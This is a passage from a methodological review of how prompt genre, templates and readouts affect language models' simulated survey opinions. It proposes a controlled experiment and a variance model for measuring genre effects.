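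Chance may also make the base models' group differences look larger than they are. Two sets of 82 answers drawn from the same even split over four options would differ by about 0.11 in total variation distance on average. If the researchers measured distances question by question, the true differences between the base models' groups are less than 70% of those between the human groups.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is playing a Democrat, and that this reduces many possible voices to one character. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes the output less varied. Even at a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more likely, the post-trained models' answers shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs as the base models' answers.

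The researchers asked the post-trained models for "the response that a person with the following attribute would give", which is nearly a request for a typical Democrat's answer. Because the prompt frame changed along with the model type, the doubled group differences may also come partly from that instruction.

A comparison within the base models is closer to a test of genre, because the weights stay the same. For estimation, the models continued a line of data introduced as the "estimated distribution" of a population's answers, which implies that the author is an analyst. The transcript came closer to the public than estimation did on Wasserstein distance for all three base models, but on total variation only for Olmo 3 7B. This comparison still doesn't isolate genre, because only the estimation prompt listed the answer options and the readouts differed.

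### Interview details and individual people

If a remark about party can shift a simulated group, a few facts about a person might also help predict that person's behavior. Binz and colleagues tested this at scale with Psych-201, their collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. Before each transcript, they added a question-and-answer interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education and, where available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores.

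The details barely improved the models' predictions. Cohen's d, the change in average prediction error divided by its standard deviation, ranged from −0.02 for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to 0.02 for the base model Llama 3.1 70B, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The benefit was also small when the analysis was limited to experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

This is consistent with the results on groups. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with an item. Knowing the party lets a model reproduce both groups exactly, but its best guess about any one person is wrong 40% of the time. The task was also very different from a survey. Many of the experiments involve choosing between gambles or judging whether a string of letters is a word, and each transcript already contains the person's earlier choices. After a hundred of those, knowing that the person is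 35 adds little. The text that followed the added turns was also still the record of an experiment, so its genre didn't change. The result is a good reason to doubt claims about simulating particular individuals, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an interview frame changes a population's measured position.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared the interview format with two other ways of assigning a role, "You are" and "Think of", on opinion questions. It combined each format with three ways of conveying race and gender (a surname with a title, a plain description, and labelled categories). Five instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama 3 family, two from OLMo 2, and Gemma 3 27B, answered 100 Pew questions as members of eight groups.

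For OLMo 2 7B, the most accurate of the five models, the interview frame reduced the Wasserstein distance from about 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt described the person, but the distance stayed at 0.14 when the prompt gave only a name. In the overall comparison, the answers from Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were further from the public's than random answers were. Llama 3.3 70B gave one option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases, so no frame could help it much.

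The format made a bigger difference when the models wrote open-ended self-descriptions. When asked in English to think of a described Hispanic person and write as that person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English. With the interview format, it wrote none in another language. An interview can therefore strongly change how a post-trained model portrays a character, but this result, like Huang and Lee's for chat models, may not carry over to base models.

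### Sensitive questions and the interviewer's presence

People answer differently when someone is listening. One example is what survey researchers call *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, particularly when respondents feel judged. Promising anonymity can reduce it, as can asking respondents what other people think.

Answers also depend on who the interviewer is. *Surveyor Gender Modifies Average Survey Responses* (2018) reports that the surveyor's gender affected average responses in household surveys in four Sub-Saharan African countries. *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys* (2024) examines how much answers depend on the individual interviewer in surveys that reach people in more than one way, including answers to sensitive political questions such as trust in the government. Interviewers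 may also affect whether people answer at all. *Effects of interviewers on response to income and wealth items* (2026) relates response to how many people the interviewers expect to disclose their income.

Part of a genre effect comes from the same person saying different things in different settings. A well-paid respondent might tick "disagree" on a private form that asks whether the income gap should be reduced, but soften the answer when speaking to an interviewer who probably earns less. If a base model has learned this pattern, its answers in interview transcripts should be more socially acceptable than its answers in survey records, even when both documents describe the same person.

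The closest evidence comes from instruction-tuned models. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, simulated 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. On nine items, they labelled one option or end of the scale as socially desirable, such as more spending on health insurance for people who can't afford it. They measured how much closer the model's answers were to that end than the real answers, as a fraction of the scale. For items without an ordered scale, they measured how much more often the model chose the desirable option. The average difference was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini.

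Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of addressing the model as "you", reduced the gap for the 8B Llama model and GPT-4.1-mini, much as indirect questions do with people. But a preamble saying that nobody would judge the answers did not reliably reduce it for any model, and moved GPT-4.1-mini further from the human answers. That is hard to explain if the model is imitating a nervous respondent, and fits better with an assistant whose training favours certain answers. Politics is also a confound, because the desirable answer was the more left-leaning one on all nine items.

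Chapala and colleagues tested no base models, and none of the base-model experiments above varied the interviewer's presence, so it is unknown whether base models reproduce this human effect. An experiment could give a base model the same sensitive questions, after the same earlier answers, in an interview transcript and in an anonymous form that the respondent fills in alone. Some questions should have a socially approved answer that is not the left-wing one, such as whether the respondent voted or gives to charity. Changing only the interviewer's name in the transcript could also show whether the model's respondents adjust their answers to the person asking.

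## Forum threads and other public writing

Unlike someone picked and questioned by an interviewer, marta_k, the forum member in the running example, volunteered an opinion about the gap between rich and poor. This user came across a poll, voted and decided to tell strangers about it. Most people who saw the same poll probably wrote nothing.

### What a thread supplies that a form does not

Reddit, the discussion site that most of the research below uses, consists of many communities called subreddits. A community's name indicates who is likely to be reading, and the item about rich and poor would get different answers from a forum for landlords than from one for trade unionists. The title, written by whoever started the thread, also affects who replies. "Should the government do more about inequality?" attracts different people from "Why does nobody tax these parasites?" Below the title are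 earlier replies, often with votes that show which ones the community liked. The next reply comes from someone who wanted to write it, rather than someone who only agreed to answer a survey.

Unlike the earlier answers in a survey record, the earlier replies in a thread come from other people. A comment in favour of redistribution suggests a left-leaning community, which makes agreement more likely, but it also gives a dissenter something to argue with. A base model continuing the thread could therefore shift towards that comment's view or away from it.

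### Who uses the site, who replies and what they reply to

If a base model agrees with a survey item more often in a forum thread than in a survey record, the difference could have three causes: the site's users differ from the public, only some of those users post, and earlier comments affect what people write.

Reddit's users differ from the public. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 26% of US adults use the site, including about four in ten college graduates but only 15% of adults with no education beyond high school. The people who regularly get news there are probably closer to those who would discuss the income gap. According to Pew's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025), 67% of this group are men, 39% are under 30 and only 2% are 65 or older, although people 65 or older make up more than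 a fifth of US adults. Democrats and Democratic leaners make up 63% of the group, and Republicans and Republican leaners 34%.

Reddit's mix of parties may matter less than it seems. Suppose that 85% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans agree that the government should do more (invented figures). Then 65% would agree in a public split evenly between the parties, and 71% would agree in one with Reddit's mix. A 20-point gap between a thread and a survey record would therefore need some further explanation, though a single subreddit can be far more one-sided than the whole site.

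Part of that explanation could be who posts. A language model learns from posts, so each person counts in proportion to how many comments they write, and people who only read are left out. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recruited 520 people in the United States through Reddit advertisements and invited them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in six private communities. Only 331 commented at all, and they wrote 5,819 comments, or about 18 each. Silence is probably more common on ordinary forums, because these people had signed up to discuss politics and members of two of the six communities earned $2 for each day they commented.

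People who saw the discussions as toxic or disrespectful were more likely to stay silent, but demographics did not significantly predict silence. Among those who commented, people who saw the discussions this way tended to write more. The heavier commenters were also more often men, more interested in politics, and more likely to see their own views as far from the group's. The people who comment most in a thread may therefore not be typical of the community, let alone the public.

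The third cause, the earlier comments, can change what one person writes. A joke about guillotines at the top of a thread invites more jokes, while a table of tax rates invites corrections. Votes have a slower effect. Oswald and colleagues found that participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes went on to comment more. If this holds elsewhere, a community gradually hears more from people whose comments it upvotes.

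The makeup of the site and the decision to post mostly affect who answers, rather than what the same author says. Earlier comments influence both who joins in and what each author says.

### The running item in two threads

A researcher might try to remove these influences by leaving out the community or starting the discussion with a neutral reply. The two versions below do this. They also use numbered usernames, because "marta_k" suggests a woman, perhaps from central Europe.

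| Version | Text that the model receives | Cues that the researcher has added |
|---|---|---|
| No named community | POLL: The government should do more to reduce the gap between rich and poor. / A. Strongly agree / B. Agree / C. Disagree / D. Strongly disagree / user_5817 wrote: I voted | Someone chose to start this poll; the author voted and wants others to know |
| Neutral first reply | (The same poll) / user_2203 wrote: Interesting question. I'll check back for the results. / user_5817 wrote: I voted | The same cues, plus a polite reader who takes no side and gives no vote |

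When the prompt names no community, the model has to average over the places where such a poll might appear. Political forums probably make up much of that average, because that is where people start polls about inequality.

The neutral reply still carries information. The first reply on a divisive subject usually takes a side, so a neutral one suggests that the forum is unusually civil or that few people there care. It also sets an example of replying without naming an option, which could make the model less likely to follow "I voted" with a letter. A researcher who reads label probabilities should compare the total probability of the four letters in the two versions before comparing the opinions.

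### Training on a source and naming it

Models trained on different text can give very different political answers. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), pretrained models landed in all four quadrants of the political compass, which has an economic and a social axis. But those models also differed in size and design, so training copies of one model on different sources isolates the effect of the text better.

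Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, used BERT, a model that fills in blanks in a sentence. BERT is neither a base model in the sense used here nor a post-trained one. The researchers trained separate copies on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio, published a week before a Pew survey. They then turned the survey questions into sentences with a blank, such as one in which closing most businesses was "[BLANK]" to address the outbreak. They scored an answer like "necessary" by dividing its probability after the extra training by its probability before.

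Across outlets and questions, these scores had a correlation of 0.458 with the share of each outlet's audience that gave the answer. For BERT without the extra training, the correlation was 0.274. The researchers also added up the probabilities of synonyms, such as "required" and "compulsory" for "necessary". This step mattered at least as much as the extra training, since the correlation fell to 0.190 without it.

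So an outlet's text contains information about its audience's opinions. But the coverage may not have shaped those opinions, because people also choose outlets that suit them. The scores still helped predict the answers after the researchers controlled for age, education, race and gender, but two people alike in all of these can differ in politics and choose their news accordingly.

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) compared training a model on a source with naming that source in the prompt. They identified Republican and Democratic Twitter users by the politicians they followed, took about 4.76 million tweets from each side, and trained one copy of GPT-2, a small base model, on each set. They then had each model complete sentences about 30 people and groups, such as "Joe Biden is the", 1,000 times per person or group, and used a classifier to score the completions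 as positive, neutral or negative. They used these scores to predict which party's supporters had rated each person or group more favourably in a national survey.

For comparison, they named the party in the prompt of an ordinary base model, with the words "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". They tried four sentence endings with every method:

| Method | Correct with the worst ending | Correct with the best ending |
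|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, party named in the prompt | 72.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie (a larger base model), party named in the prompt | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-2, trained further on the party's tweets | 84.7% | 97.3% |

Democrats gave the higher rating on 70% of the items, so always answering "Democrats" would score 70%. Naming the party therefore improved GPT-2's predictions very little, whereas training it on the party's tweets made them nearly perfect. Naming the party worked almost as well for Curie (93.3%) as training did for GPT-2 (97.3%). With 30 items, that gap is about one item, although Curie reached 93.3% with only one of the four endings.

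Training a model on a community's tweets changes its weights, so that nearly every likely author of the next tweet belongs to that community. Naming the community in the prompt works only through what the model has already learned about the name, as with the web addresses that steer some base models. The name can also mislead, because few Democrats begin a tweet with "As a Democrat, I think", and some who do may be about to disagree with their party.

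The trained models may also have been repeating tweets from their training data rather than simulating a community. With the most accurate ending, about two thirds of the tweets they generated were copies. Simply searching the two sets of tweets for each name and scoring the results with the same classifier got 93.3% of the items right, so a model could do well by mostly repeating what it had seen. It is less clear how such a model would answer about someone the community had never discussed.

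Evidence on naming more specific sources is mixed. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, had two post-trained Gemini models write comments on news stories about COVID-19 and compared them with popular comments from 207 subreddits. Telling the models which subreddit they were writing for made them more accurate about how positive or negative each community was overall. But the share of individual comments with the right attitude rose only from 59% to 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fell from 63% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evidently, a model can reproduce a community's general attitude without predicting its reaction to particular stories.

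Naming a political slant in the prompt may have even less effect on base models. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) compared articles that models wrote after left-wing, unbiased and right-wing prompts. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models shifted in the direction of the prompt, but the base models showed no consistent response. If the prompts requested the slant, this is unsurprising, because base models are not trained to follow requests. Prompting them with the masthead and opening lines of a partisan newspaper might have had more effect.

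### Five framings and 1.2 million choices

The largest experiment on forum and other public framings used post-trained models. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences between two options stay the same when the surrounding task changes. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

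Each prompt began with a statement that the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary), and had an instruction after the options to write the piece and choose between them. In a neutral version, the model only had to compare the options and choose one. It could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. Each pair of options appeared in both orders to offset position bias.

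In one half of the study, models compared 15 countries, two at a time, on six traits, such as which had better vibes, cooler people or a higher life expectancy. The researchers tested whether each model's choices on each trait differed between each pair of framings, which made 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, where chance would give about 5%. The share was 40% for the four subjective traits and 31% for democracy and life expectancy, which have published indicators. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed most often, in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the small Llama model's least often, in 15.

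The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to check whether any change to the prompt or the settings would have done the same:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| The framing | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording of the same framing, such as "composing" for "writing" | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The sampling temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

These controls are good evidence that framing matters more than wording, at least for this model and one set of paraphrases. When the researchers compared the framings again in the new wording, 31 of 60 comparisons shifted, so the effect does not depend on one particular phrase.

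The other half of the study used 50 outcomes, including a nuclear war, receiving $1 million, averting one death in South Asia and saving 100 elephants. The researchers used the model's choices to estimate a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome, with "no change" fixed at zero. The ratio of two utilities is an exchange rate. For example, if averting a death has a utility of 4 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 2 in one framing, averting a death is worth two $1 million payments. If the utilities are 5 and 1 in another framing, it is worth five payments, and the exchange rate has changed 2.5-fold.

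For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the largest exchange rate across the five framings by the smallest. The median ratio averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for the small Llama model to 3.68 for Claude. The rate between money and a human life changed by a factor of about 1.9.

The figure of 2.47 needs more caution than the 37%. The largest of five noisy estimates divided by the smallest is always above 1, even if the framings make no difference, and the ratio can become very large when one of the utilities is close to zero. Trhlik and colleagues ran the paraphrase and temperature checks only on the choices between countries, so they didn't measure how much the exchange rates would have varied under the same framing. The median ratio was also smaller when the model had to answer without reasoning, falling from 2.33 to 1.36 for Qwen3. The choices between countries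 shifted more without reasoning, with 41 of Llama 3.3 70B's 60 comparisons shifting instead of 22.

The order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between framings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Nuclear war and mass extinction ranked near the bottom for every model in every framing. Still, about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two framings. Most of the movement was among outcomes of the same kind, such as averting deaths in different regions or saving different animals.

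In this half of the study, pairs of framings that included the Reddit framing produced rank shifts 39% larger than other pairs. Claude ranked being in debt and a crash in house prices higher in the Reddit framing than in the others. These rankings sound more like a familiar kind of Reddit comment than a new view of debt. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell a change in preferences from a change in the model's guess about what the user expects.

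### Writing a post on request and continuing a thread

Asking a post-trained model for a Reddit post is different from having it continue a thread. The implied author is an assistant helping someone write a post, and it may write what it takes to be a typical post or one it expects the user to like. The request in Trhlik and colleagues' study also named no subreddit and included no earlier replies or votes, and the implied author was answering a request rather than choosing to speak up. At most, the responses could reflect an assistant's idea of who uses Reddit.

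Given a forum thread, a base model writes what a plausible next poster would write, which may be rude, off topic or wrong rather than helpful. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) found that base models sounded more like real posters than the other models did. They had nine models reply to messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit and trained a classifier to separate the replies from human ones. In the initial comparison, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model, but it was least accurate for the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus. For nearly all the models, the toxicity of a reply helped the classifier tell it from a human one.

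This result concerns style, and it probably understates the difference between the two tasks, because the base models also received a request and a description of the user to imitate. Replies that sounded human could still differ from people's in content. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was among the harder models to detect, but its replies differed from people's in as many topics and emotions as almost any other model's.

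No published experiment appears to have given a base model the same opinion items in a forum thread and in a survey record. Trhlik and colleagues included two base models in a side experiment, but asked them to write pieces on set topics and scored the text for emotion and personality. The typical difference from a reference text was only 0.3 percentage points. Lin and colleagues' prompts for GPT-3 included a blog post and a chat between two users, but the questions had right answers. For the item about rich and poor, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Reddit's mix of users would push a base model towards agreement, but threads also attract people who came to argue.

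## How to measure a genre effect

To find out whether a forum thread changes a base model's answers, a researcher has to change the genre and keep everything else the same. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for current base models with all four genres. Grief-Albert and colleagues came closest, but they changed the readout along with the genre.

### The same items in every document

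The experiment could look like this:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Items | 50 statements, half of them left-wing and half right-wing |
| Options | The same four, with the same letters, in every genre |
| Genres | Survey record, interview transcript, forum thread, exam |
| Templates | Ten per genre |
| Option orders | All 24 for label probabilities, four for sampled text |
| Readouts | Label probabilities and sampled text, from the same prompts |
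| Models | The base and post-trained versions of several models |

Reading label probabilities takes 4 × 10 × 50 × 24 = 48,000 runs per model, each of which computes a single token. Sampling text takes more computation. With four answer orders instead of 24, chosen so that each option appears once in each position, and 25 continuations per prompt, the model generates 200,000 short texts. A university group could do both. Including right-wing statements keeps a general tendency to agree from being mistaken for a left-wing position.

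The answer options have to stay the same across genres because changing them can reverse an answer. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the post-trained GPT-4o-mini judged whether one business model was better than another. It almost always answered "No" when offered yes or no, but leaned towards yes on a five-point scale. If the exam used one set of options and the survey record used the other, the researcher would mistake this reversal for a genre effect.

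Both the base and post-trained versions should receive the plain documents. The post-trained version should also receive them inside its chat template, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the format. A chat template is less useful for a base model. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B was given a prompt in a chat template and put 99.9% of its next-token probability on words that continued the chat markers, such as "thought" and "system". Any worked examples should also be the same for both versions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave base models three examples and their instruction-tuned partners none, which is understandable but adds another difference between them.

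It also helps to use models whose weights the researcher can store. When Huang and Lee repeated their original prompt one to two months later, the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real answers on vaccine safety had fallen by 0.085 for GPT-5.4-mini and risen by 0.044 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could not tell whether the companies had updated the models or the results varied between runs.

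### Why one template per genre is not enough

If each genre has only one template, the genre and the wording always change together. A difference in measured opinions between the survey record and the forum thread might come from the genre, but it might equally come from the username or the words "I voted". Adding more items doesn't separate these effects, because every item uses the same two templates.

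Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the results. Huang and Lee wrote two further versions of their formal survey prompt. Both mostly changed the answers in the same direction as the original did, but in 6 of 12 comparisons their predicted distributions fitted the real answers significantly better or worse than the original's. Replacing a dollar amount with an income bracket in the casual prompt moved GPT-5.4-mini's answers on vaccine safety 0.118 further from the respondents' and Claude's 0.132 closer. These were chat models, but *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) also tested the Pythia family of base models. In all the models it covers except two small versions of GPT-2, the template explained more of the variation in next-token scores than the question did.

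The templates within a genre should therefore vary in features that the genre doesn't fix, such as the respondent number, speaker labels, spacing and length. If every survey record is a labelled list and every forum thread is running prose, even ten templates per genre will confound genre with layout, which changed chat models' answers in Huang and Lee's experiment. Both genres therefore need some templates in each layout. Templates drawn from real documents are probably better than invented ones, and a reader who hasn't seen the genre labels should be able to identify each template's genre.

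### A model of the variation

Let y be the percentage of probability on the left-wing side of an item, for one template and one order of the options. A simple model splits y into parts:

y = μ + item(i) + genre(g) + template(t within g) + order(o) + item × genre(i, g) + error

μ is the overall average. The item term allows for some statements attracting more left-wing answers than others in every genre, and the order term does the same for the order of the options. Each template belongs to only one genre, so its term is nested within that genre. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) also nests prompt variations within tasks. The researcher treats items and templates as random samples from the many that could have been used, and the four genres as fixed because they are the genres of interest.

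The item-by-genre term lets a genre's effect vary by item. Suppose a forum thread raises the left-wing share by 10 points on half the items and lowers it by 10 points on the rest. The average gap is zero, although the genre changed the share on every item. A study should therefore publish the gap for each item as well as the average.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a model of this kind and divides each source of variance by the number of things sampled. Adapted to the gap between two genres, with N shared items and T templates in each genre, the formula is:

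Var(gap) = 2 × [σ²(template) / T + σ²(item × genre) / N + σ²(error) / (N × T)]

The item and order terms cancel because both genres use the same items and orders. The error term here is the error that remains after averaging over orders. If the researcher is drawing conclusions only about these 50 items, the item-by-genre term drops out too. Adding items shrinks the last two terms but doesn't change the template term. A confidence interval that ignores templates therefore becomes more misleading as items are added, as Messing shows in simulations. In Messing's tests on safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

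### A gap that shrinks

Suppose a researcher starts with one survey record and one forum thread (all figures here are invented). Averaged over 50 items and all orders, the left-wing share is 55% in the survey record and 67% in the forum thread. The difference between the documents has a standard deviation of 14 points across items, so the standard error appears to be 14 / √50 = 2.0 points. The 12-point gap is six times that, so the researcher could easily publish it.

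The researcher then writes four more templates for each genre and gets these left-wing shares:

| Genre | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Template 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey record | 55 | 63 | 58 | 66 | 58 | 60 |
| Forum thread | 67 | 61 | 70 | 57 | 65 | 64 |

The average gap is only 4 points. Comparing only the fourth template of each genre gives a gap of 9 points in the opposite direction.

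The new standard error depends on how far each template is from its genre's average. The squared distances add up to 78 for the survey record and 104 for the forum thread. Dividing the total of 182 by 8 (ten templates minus two averages) gives a variance of 22.75. The standard error of the gap is therefore √(22.75 × (1/5 + 1/5)) = 3.0 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 11, which includes zero, so there may be a genre effect, but these ten templates don't establish one.

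With one template per genre, the same variance gives the original result a standard error of √(2 × 22.75) = 6.7 points, not the naive 2.0, so the gap of 12 points was less than two standard errors. Using 500 items would have cut the naive standard error to 0.6 but hardly changed the correct one, which would fall to 1.5 with 20 templates per genre.

### How much templates matter in practice

Messing found little variation between prompts in some cases. On MMLU, the knowledge test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and the terms involving prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. But MMLU questions have right answers, which limit how much a model's responses vary.

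Personality tests are closer to opinion surveys, and the results there are much worse. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and no base models. The models answered as five different people. For each person, the researchers combined five wordings of the description, five task instructions, five wordings of the item and five sets of option symbols, such as A to E or 1 to 5, which gave 3,125 prompts per item across the five people. Of these five factors, only the choice of person should affect the answer much.

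Two prompts that described the same person and had the same meaning typically produced answers half a point to a full point apart on a five-point scale. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the description of the person.

The researchers also calculated how much of the variation each component explained. They squared the Wasserstein distance between every pair of prompts, added up the squares and divided by the number of prompts. They then did the same separately for the prompts that described each person and added the results. The proportional drop from the first total to the second is the share of the variation that the choice of person explains. They repeated the calculation for the other four components, which are artefacts. On the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test, the four artefacts together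 explained more of the variation than the person did on some items, even in the 14-billion-parameter models. On a test of darker traits such as narcissism, they accounted for 80% to 100% of the explained variation on the median item in most models.

The comparison is slightly biased against the models because it sets four artefacts against one real difference. If all five components mattered equally, the artefacts would account for 80%. The five people also came from a single collection of synthetic descriptions, which may contain little about narcissism. Still, the effect depends so much on option symbols that there is good reason to keep them identical across genres. The method also suits a genre study, with genre in place of the person, because it compares whole distributions and doesn't require a single score for each answer.

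If a model's answers barely change when part of the prompt changes, the model may be making little use of that part. Llama 3.2 1B hardly changed its answers when the researchers reworded the description, but it hardly used the description. In a genre study, a small gap between genres means little unless the same model responds to the content of the items, for example by reversing its answer when a statement is negated.

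### Checking that the answers are answers

Researchers should report each genre's valid mass, the total probability of the option labels, next to its result. Excluding cases with low valid mass, as Ansari does, is sensible but can change what the researcher is comparing. When Shapira and colleagues reversed the order of their game instructions, the number of comparisons that passed their filters fell from 106 to 62. If contentious items pass the filter as exam questions but not as forum threads, the two genres are measured on different sets of questions. The main comparison should use only items that pass in every genre.

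An item that fails should count as missing. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) leaves a model's variability undefined when the model returns fewer than two valid answers, because a score of zero would make refusal look like perfect stability. A high valid mass does not guarantee a stable answer. In Schwager and colleagues' study, Qwen3 8B put only 0.1% of its probability outside the options, yet its answers on the Big Five Inventory differed by an average of 0.63 steps between equivalent prompts.

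The two readouts should also agree. For each item and template, researchers can measure the total variation distance between the label probabilities and the distribution of classified texts. With 100 usable texts and a nearly even split over four options, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.07. A much larger distance means that at least one readout is misleading, and a genre gap that appears in only one of them needs an explanation before it counts as a change of opinion.

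Results from post-trained models suggest that disagreement will be common. Ahnert and colleagues changed the order and labelling of the options and measured how consistent the answers from each readout were, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. First-token probabilities scored between 0.23 and 0.34, depending on model size. Classified free text scored 0.54 to 0.76 in models with at least 7 billion parameters, but only 0.20 in the smallest ones.

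In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed models posts by politicians and measured each model's stance with five multiple-choice prompts and two writing prompts, one for a social media reply and one for a comment. They examined 1,460 posts on which the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B gave the same stance in at least four of the multiple-choice prompts. Its reply expressed that stance on 59.8% of these posts, and its comment on 55.4%. Part of the disagreement came from the model used to classify the texts, which misclassified 4 of 35 replies and 7 of 35 comments in a human check. A genre study needs a second classifier and some human coding in each genre, since sarcasm in a forum thread is probably harder to classify than an interview answer.

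### Neutral answers

Osman and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using only the multiple-choice prompts. These offered "neutral" and "not sure" as well as "support" and "oppose". In the table, agreement is how often the five prompts produced the same stance.

| Model | Neutral answers | Agreement, all answers | Agreement without neutral or unsure answers |
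|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 3.1% | 60.8% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 22.1% | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 11.4% | 61.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 5.1% | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 16.2% | 54.2% | 70.3% |

Gemma became much less consistent with instruction tuning when all its answers were counted, but its consistency hardly changed when neutral and unsure answers were excluded. Most of the apparent loss came from switching between taking a side and being neutral, rather than between support and opposition. However, the two versions gave neutral answers to different posts, so the second comparison used a different set of posts for each. The base models also had to follow instructions they weren't trained to follow, and Llama's 0% may mean that the neutral option had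 no effect on its answers.

The item about rich and poor has no neutral option, so probability that would go to a neutral answer has to be spread over the four available answers or go to other text. Repeating the experiment with "neither agree nor disagree" added would show whether a genre changes the model's opinions or only how often it gives one. The neutral share should stay separate from the left–right score, because averaging it in as a midpoint would give a document full of neutral answers the same score as one with equal numbers of strong supporters and strong opponents.

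### Consistency without a position

A model can also give similar answers everywhere because it has no view to change. This complicates a well-known result from *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), which measured whether models of that period gave similar answers to related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. The study used more than 8,000 questions about some 300 topics.

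Their measure builds on the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log(P(i) / M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log(Q(i) / M(i))

For a set of answers, Moore and colleagues find the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all of them, and then average the answers' divergences from that central distribution. Zero means that all the answers are identical. They give 0.46 as the maximum for two options, which fits the square root of the formula with natural logarithms, so the invented examples here use the square root:

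| Model | Probability of supporting euthanasia, question 1 | Question 2 | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Supportive | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Contradictory | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The undecided model looks about ten times as consistent as the supportive one, although it has no clear position and its slight preference switches direction. Moore and colleagues deliberately counted a model that is evenly divided every time as consistent, to distinguish it from one that switches from one confident answer to another.

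The average inconsistency within a topic was 0.12 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, 0.19 for its chat version and 0.29 for people. The base model's scores varied less by topic, from 0.07 to 0.20, than the chat version's, which ranged from 0 to 0.45. A base model with steady opinions could produce these figures, but so could one whose answers were always near an even split. A genre study should report each answer's distance from an even split, which would distinguish the two cases.

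Moore and colleagues also compared multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones, but only in chat models. For the open-ended answers, they asked each model for a paragraph of arguments and had the chat version of Llama 3 judge which side the paragraph favoured. Most models were somewhat less consistent in their open-ended answers. Within topics, multiple-choice answers were 27% more consistent for Yi and 57% more consistent for a Japanese model, but 20% less consistent for Llama 2. Because a request for arguments is a different kind of document from a lettered question, these figures combine a change of readout with a change of frame. Taking both readouts from the same prompt keeps the frame constant.

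### Opinions that go together

Two groups can have the same average survey answers even when the individuals in them answer very differently. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, asking all of them in a single conversation in each run. The study compared short answers with answers given after some reasoning. It also compared sampling with *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token.

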